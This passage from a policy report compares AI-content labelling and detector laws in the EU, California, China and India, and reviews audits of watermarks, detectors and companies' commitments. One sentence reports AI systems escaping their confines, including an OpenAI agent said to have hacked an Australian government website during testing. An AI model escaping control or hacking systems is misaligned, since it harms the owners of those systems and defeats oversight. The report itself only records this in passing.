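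The legislature originally set the start date at 1 January 2026. AB 853, an amendment signed by the governor in October 2025, moved it to 2 August 2026, the same day the EU's duty starts. The amendment also requires large platforms to show users the provenance information found in posts from January 2027, and adds duties for makers of cameras and phones from 2028.

AB 853 also covers the open-weight models that Article 50(2) leaves out. From January 2027, websites that offer generative AI systems for download may not knowingly offer one that fails to add the required disclosures. No other law discussed here sets such a condition on distribution, though it does not require a detector. The rule could be hard to apply, because users can often remove the code that adds a watermark, and a hosting site may not know whether a given system's marks work.

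### China and India

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025 and cover text as well as images, audio and video. Providers must put a hidden label in a file's metadata that identifies the content as AI-generated and names the provider. For content that could mislead the public, such as realistic faces or chatbot text, they must also add a label that people can see or hear. The measures encourage watermarks but do not require them.

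Online platforms do much of the checking. They must look for the hidden label and tell users when a post is AI-generated. If a post has no label but the person who posted it says AI made it, the platform marks it as possibly AI-generated. If the platform finds other traces of AI, it marks the post as suspected of being AI-generated. This scheme helps people who see the post on the platform, but it gives little help to someone who receives the same picture by email, because the measures do not require developers to offer a public detector.

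In another respect, China is closer than the EU to setting a condition for release. Providers of public AI services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms, which in practice happens before a major chatbot opens to the public. The labelling measures require providers to include information about their labels in these filings. Chinese officials can therefore examine a company's labelling before launch, which no European authority does. They check that labels exist but don't assess the accuracy of a detector.

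Users can ask a Chinese provider for content without a visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it. The provider must then keep a record for at least six months. This option helps designers who do not want a caption across a picture. However, the record links a person to what they made, whereas the European Commission wants detection in the EU to work without information about the creator.

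India amended its rules for online services in February 2026, effective on the 20th. The changes apply to realistic synthetic audio, images and video, so they don't cover an AI-written essay. A service that lets people create such content must label it clearly and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata with a unique identifier. It must not let users remove the label or the metadata.

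The largest social media companies in India must ask users whether a post is synthetic, check the answer with technical tools, and label the post if it is. They therefore need detectors, but the rules don't require anyone to give the public one. A company that ignores the rules can lose its legal protection against liability for what users post. This penalty mainly affects platforms and has little effect on a developer that only publishes a model's weights.

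### How close the laws come to the 2023 proposal

| | Is a mark required? | Is a public detector required? | When is it due? | Is an error rate set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 proposal | No, the developer chooses the method | Yes, free for everyone | Before release | No, left to regulators |
| EU | Yes, including in text | Yes, but the Code lets signatories limit text detectors to experts | When the system goes on the market, or by 2 December 2026 for older systems | No |
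| California | Yes, in images, audio and video | Yes, for the same media | From 2 August 2026, for systems with over a million monthly users | No |
| China | Yes, including in text | No | From 1 September 2025 | No |
| India | Yes, in realistic audio, images and video | No | From 20 February 2026 | No |

The EU has adopted most of the proposal's timing and scope, but not its burden of proof. A developer tests its own detector and can release the system without showing the results to anyone. Knott and colleagues therefore overstated the law's reach when they wrote that the EU had put their argument into law.

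For pictures and recordings, California comes closer to the original proposal than the EU does, because its statute requires a public detector, while the EU's detector depends on a voluntary code. California's requirement doesn't cover text. China is the only one of the four that requires an official check before launch, but that check covers labels, not detection tools. India's rules are furthest from the proposal because they target harmful fakes on platforms and have little to do with how developers release models.

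None of these laws sets an acceptable error rate, so it is hard to say what counts as a "working" detector. The EU could set one most easily, because the Code already provides for benchmarks that the AI Office endorses, and the office must review the Code at least every two years. An agreed test with a maximum false positive rate would give signatories a standard to meet before launch, even if no regulator had to approve the result.

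## How outsiders can check whether a developer followed its release practice

Developers test their own detectors, and no law in the EU, California, China or India requires them to publish the results before a launch. Outsiders who want to know whether a company had a working detector in time have to rely on what the company discloses and what they can test in its products.

| Question | Who can answer it? | How? |
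|---|---|---|
| Does the output carry a mark? | Outsiders, if they can read that kind of mark | Generate samples and check them |
| Is there a detector, and who may use it? | Outsiders | Look for it and ask for access |
| When did it open? | Outsiders, at least roughly | Use announcements and archived web pages |
| How often is it wrong? | The developer, or outsiders with enough access | Run it on many human and AI-generated items |
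| Did the developer test it before launch? | The developer | Look at internal records |
| Did a poor result delay the launch? | The developer | Look at internal records |

### Obstacles to checking for a mark

Anyone can read signed metadata in an original file, but an outsider usually needs the developer's detector to find a watermark. In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) could not test Meta's statement that it put an invisible watermark in its images, because Meta did not share the software that detects it.

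Text is harder still to check because OpenAI and Anthropic restrict their text detectors, so most people cannot check even an essay they generated themselves. Bonk (2026) reported in *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code generated* that OpenAI applies its watermark to text and code generated in the EU. A researcher in Canada could therefore test ChatGPT, get unmarked text and wrongly conclude that OpenAI had broken its promise.

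Outsiders can study a published watermarking method, but a company may use it differently in its product. *Watermarks Without Verification* tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text, the method behind Claude's watermark, on two small open-weight models. When set to flag 1% of unmarked text, the detector caught 39% of watermarked prose passages that were 200 tokens long and 56% to 59% of those that were 400 tokens long. On code, it was barely better than guessing. Claude's own detector may do much better or worse. Outsiders don't know how strongly Anthropic applies the watermark, or whether it switches the watermark off where the next word is easy to predict.

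Outsiders can directly check a few of a developer's statements about its product. For example, Anthropic said that its watermark adds no hidden characters and uses no extra tokens. Anyone can inspect Claude's text character by character and count the tokens, and so far such checks support Anthropic's statements.

Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm that the watermark doesn't identify users. If the company gave each customer a separate key, it could trace a text by checking which key matched, and the text would look the same to everyone else. Anthropic says it cannot trace text this way, but only an audit of the keys could confirm or disprove that.

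### An audit of 50 image generators

An editor who finds an unmarked picture online cannot tell whether the generator failed to mark it or a website removed the mark. Auditors avoid this problem by generating their own samples. Rijsbosch and colleagues did this with 50 image generators in a study later published in a journal as *Missing the Mark* (2026). They found the generators through Google, Apple's app store and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

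Researchers made at least two images with each of 50 generators, using one prompt for a PhD student and another for a fake photograph of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They read each company's documentation and any public code, inspected the images' metadata, and ran the only two watermark detectors they could find. Nineteen of the generators (38%) added a machine-readable mark, though five of those marked only some images.

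| Kind of generator | Tested | With a mark |
|---|---|---|
| A company's own app for its own model, such as ChatGPT | 10 | 8 |
| An app that uses another company's model and names it | 15 | 6 |
| An open-weight model or demonstration on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 |
| An app that does not disclose whose model it uses | 15 | 3 |

Marks were common where one company controlled both the model and the app, and rare elsewhere. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs supplied many of the models behind the other apps. Both companies used an open-source watermark in some of their own products, but Rijsbosch and colleagues could not find it in many of the apps that other companies built on their models. This is a problem for Knott and colleagues' plan to regulate only the original developer, because they expected that developer's detector to recognise the output of other companies' apps too.

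Nine generators put a visible label on their images, but users could remove it in five of them by ticking a box or paying. That left four, or 8% of all the generators examined, with a label that stayed on.

The 38% figure is approximate. Rijsbosch and colleagues counted marks that a company only described in its documentation, which could make the figure too high. They could also have missed watermarks that only a private detector can read, which would make it too low. Two images per generator is also a small sample. If a generator marked half its images at random, both test images would be unmarked a quarter of the time. The EU's marking duty did not yet apply, so the study provides a baseline for later audits but doesn't show that any company violated that duty.

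### Marks on social media

In 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with C2PA provenance metadata to eight platforms to test whether the metadata would survive. None kept the metadata or let users see it, according to the copy of the article in the AI Incident Database. Only YouTube gave any sign that the video was not real, in a description that viewers had to click to read.

Outsiders need to test many posts to measure how often a platform fails to label AI-generated content. In October 2025, Indicator, a news outlet that investigates online deception, ran a test using 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only content made with its own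 tool.

In March 2026 Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved. The upload device also affected labelling, so two auditors could post the same picture on the same platform and get different results.

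Some of the failures began with the generator. Meta's assistant did not seem to attach C2PA metadata, although Meta sits on the steering committee of the group that runs the standard. It used another kind of metadata, which Instagram recognised but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news media. An auditor who looked only at LinkedIn would have counted a marked picture as unmarked. Tests of platforms are good evidence of what readers see, but to judge whether the developer marked a picture, an auditor has to check the original file before uploading it.

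### An audit of detectors

The most relevant audit so far came after the EU and California duties took effect in August 2026. Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for public detectors from 13 companies whose products were popular enough for California's law to apply. The companies included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Midjourney, the voice company ElevenLabs and the music generator Suno. The audit left out Anthropic, which does not generate realistic images or video.

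Seven of the 13 did not appear to have a dedicated public detector. Among the detectors for the other six, only one recognised every test image from its own company's generator.

According to Indicator, the missing detectors seemed to break the law. The case is stronger under California's law than under the EU's, which gave existing systems until December to comply. Some of the missing detectors may have become available since. EBU (2026), the association of European public broadcasters, reports that Meta, TikTok and other companies introduced detectors around that summer. Mistral opened one in December.

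The missed images are harder to interpret. The audit included 243 tests, or about 19 per company. A detector that catches 95% of images, a respectable rate for a watermark, would still miss at least one of 20 about 64% of the time. But if a detector that relies on signed metadata misses an original image, the generator probably didn't attach the metadata.

Outsiders could not run a similar audit of most text detectors because they could not get access to them. In December, Scott Aaronson, a former OpenAI researcher, said he was "gratified" by the EU's law but "disappointed" that the public still had no effective detection tools (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*).

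### Scoring companies' promises

Other researchers compare companies' promises with the evidence those companies have published. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed eight commitments, first agreed in July 2023. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched for company documents published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company, agreed on 75.6% of the 480 decisions, and settled the rest with their co-authors. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

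Companies did best on the commitment about watermarks and metadata, averaging 92.2%, but that average is inflated. The commitment covered only audio and visual content, and half the companies did not make models for either, so many got full marks because they had nothing to watermark. The eight that did make such models averaged about 84%, including Apple, which scored zero.

One of the four questions on this commitment is close to Knott and colleagues' rule. It asks whether the company has developed a tool for checking if its own system made a piece of content. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all got full marks on the commitment. Yet less than a year after the cut-off for evidence, Indicator found that Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators. The two results are compatible because a company can publish a sincere account of a marking system that works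 badly. Wang and colleagues gave points for documents, while Indicator tested what happened to actual posts.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual scorecard on which Wang and colleagues modelled their method, also measures openness rather than whether a detector works. Its 100 indicators cover what developers disclose about how they build their models, what the models are like and how people use them. A high score can help an auditor find the right documents, but someone still has to test the detector.

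### When silence counts as failure

Wang and colleagues gave a company zero on a question if they didn't find enough public evidence. They acknowledged that most of the companies hadn't promised to publish such evidence, so some may have kept a commitment without saying so. Eleven of the 16 companies got zero for protecting their models' files from theft, but a company with good security might keep the details private to avoid helping thieves.

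Rijsbosch and colleagues found that six of the image generators they tested had an invisible watermark that the company did not mention. A study based only on company documents would have counted all six as unmarked.

When a developer has not said whether it follows a practice, outsiders can record that separately from a "No". *Indicator Watermarking* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, compared eight developers. On text watermarks, it listed OpenAI as "No" because OpenAI had said that it had developed one and was still looking into alternatives. It listed Anthropic as "None found", which leaves open the possibility that a watermark existed, a distinction that is lost if both entries are scored as zero.

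If a company promised a public detector and nobody can find one, it has failed, because people can't use a detector they can't find. If it promised only to test the detector internally, its silence doesn't show whether it did. Asking the company can help. MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories of the White House commitments what they had done, and six replied.

A company deserves less benefit of the doubt when it could easily publish the evidence. For example, it could settle much of the argument about whether watermarks harm its model's writing by releasing matching samples with and without the watermark. According to *Watermarks Without Verification*, producing these samples takes only a change of setting. If a company refuses to release them, its claim about the watermark's effect should not count in its favor, though the refusal does not prove the claim false.

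### The Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

People can disagree about whether a company kept its promise even when the facts are public. In late March 2025, Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without the model card in which it usually reports safety tests. On 9 April, Fortune (2025) reported that this appeared to violate promises Google had made at the White House in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024.

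At the summit, Google and other companies promised to "publicly report" their models' capabilities and risk assessments (Fortune, 2025). They also promised to disclose whether outside bodies, such as government safety institutes, had taken part in testing.

Google then published a six-page card. The campaign group PauseAI cites a copy that a web archive saved on 17 April, so the card came out roughly two to three weeks after the launch. Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called its safety information "meager". Google replied that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate", and said it would publish a more detailed technical report when it made a final version of the Gemini 2.5 Pro family fully available.

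The disagreement was largely about what "release" meant. The critics counted from the day the public could first use the model, which made Google weeks late. Google tied the full report to the final version, and the card's file name described the model as a preview, so on Google's reading the full report was not yet due. The phrase "publicly report" included no deadline that could settle the disagreement.

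In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by PauseAI, that accused Google DeepMind of breaking its promises. The letter asked the company to clarify its deployment commitments and set a timeline for future safety reports, according to MLex's *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers* (2025). Google DeepMind told TIME that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from the summit, and that outside testers, including the UK government's AI security institute, had checked Gemini 2.5. One of PauseAI's complaints was that Google would not disclose who took part in its safety tests, even when reporters asked. Google DeepMind's statement answered that complaint, but five months after the model's launch.

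The critics' reading is better for safety information, because people can misuse a model as soon as they have access to it, whatever the company calls that version. Google could have published provisional test results when it launched the preview and updated them later, even though results from a preview may not hold for the final model.

Outsiders can use archived web pages to check when a company launched its chatbot and its detector, but they can't tell whether the detector was late unless the company defined "release" in advance. If previews don't count as releases, a company that kept its chatbot in preview for a year could put off its detector for a year too, even though students can hand in essays from a preview chatbot as easily as from a finished product. People could also disagree about whether a detector was ready in time if it was itself in preview, as Claude's text detector was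 when Anthropic launched Fable 5.2.

### EU enforcement

Regulators can obtain records that journalists and researchers cannot. On 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the duty to make AI-generated content detectable, according to *Europe starts enforcing AI Act rules* (Coulter, 2026). Detection tools clearly fall within these regulators' scope. *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026), an article by a consultant, says national authorities can demand documents, datasets and, in some circumstances, source code. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to them. A school could therefore report a company that refused it access to a text detector, and an authority could ask for dated test records to check whether the company had tested the detector before launch.

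It is too early to judge how well this works, especially for older systems, which had until 2 December to comply. The AI Board, which brings together the member states, had enforcement priorities and the new transparency duties on its agenda for 17 September. The European Commission's list of national contacts, last updated on 7 September, still had no designated authority for several countries.

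The missing authorities matter most for apps built on another company's model, most of which are outside the AI Office's jurisdiction. Rijsbosch and colleagues also seldom found marks in these apps. Of the 40 apps and websites they studied outside Hugging Face, only three listed a provider in an EU country, so the authorities will often have to pursue companies abroad.

The EU has set no maximum error rate, so even a diligent authority can confirm that a test took place more easily than it can confirm that the result was good enough. The public may also never see the result.

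Checking is easier when the law requires a public document. A separate EU duty requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* counted these summaries when enforcement began and found one from only one Chinese developer. This count also depended on definitions, because the researchers had to decide whether models called Luna and Sol each needed a separate summary. But nobody can make even a rough count of missing detector tests, because companies do not have to publish them.

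### Embedded assessors and promised auditors

Outside assessors who work inside a company could see what happened before a launch. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees (*An update on independent evaluators*). Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In November OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask these assessors to delay publication.

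With this kind of access, an assessor could find out whether a company tested its text detector before a launch and whether anyone raised concerns about the results. But METR and Apollo Research are known for studying dangerous abilities and deceptive behaviour in models, not the accuracy of watermarks, and OpenAI's assessors work within an agreed scope. Assessors will probably give detection tools little attention unless the companies add them to the assessors' work. This would be fairly cheap because the assessors are already there, though they might need help from watermarking specialists.

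The White House accord of September 2026 is even less certain to cover detectors. *Top AI and tech firms sign 'morally binding' accord to 'self-police' development* (Euronews, 2026) linked it to public pressure over AI systems that had escaped their confines, including an OpenAI agent that hacked into an Australian government website during testing. Those worries have little to do with identifying AI-written student essays or fake photographs.

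On 3 December the White House said that six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that. The government could still use those standards to make auditors check whether a detector passed its tests before a launch. If the standards omit detection, auditors could approve a company that released a model with no detector. Because the commitments are voluntary, a company that ignored a bad audit would mainly risk its reputation.

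### Records that developers could publish

Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, propose that developers issue a certificate before launch. It would list the languages, text lengths and kinds of editing for which the developer tested its watermark detector, and the error rates it found. They also propose that the developer recalibrate the detector regularly after launch.

Their mathematics helps explain why a single detection rate is not enough. To keep the false positive rate at or below α, a detector can flag a text of n tokens only if the tokens' average score is above

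1/2 + √(ln(1/α) / 2n)

With one tournament round and two equally likely words at every step, SynthID-Text raises a text's average watermark score from 0.5 to 0.625. If the false positive rate can be at most 0.1%, the text needs about 221 tokens for that average to reach the detection threshold.

If someone replaces 10% of the tokens at random, only 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of the scores still carry the watermark, because each score depends on five tokens. The average score falls to about 0.574, and the detector needs about 634 tokens. The actual numbers will differ because the formula is conservative and real watermarks use more rounds. But light editing can nearly triple the length a detector needs, so a developer that reports results only for long, unedited texts omits the information a teacher needs most.

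Delbianco and colleagues note that the EU's code requires signatories to provide detection results as a signed file that people can download. A student accused of cheating could use this file to prove what result the detector gave.

Developers could make their release practice much easier to check by publishing a few records for each model:

- The dates on which selected users and then the general public got access, the date on which marking began in each region, and who could use the detector at each point.
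- The test report from before the launch, with sample sizes and with error rates by language, length and amount of editing. A developer that wants to keep the report private until launch could publish its hash in advance. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file, so outsiders could later confirm that the report is the original.
- The minimum accuracy the developer had set beforehand, and whether the results delayed or changed the launch.
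- The products, settings and kinds of content for which marking is off, and roughly what share of the model's output they make up.
- Matching samples with and without the watermark, and the detector's score for each, so that researchers can repeat part of the test.
- Later changes to the detector, including confirmed false positives and what the developer did about them.
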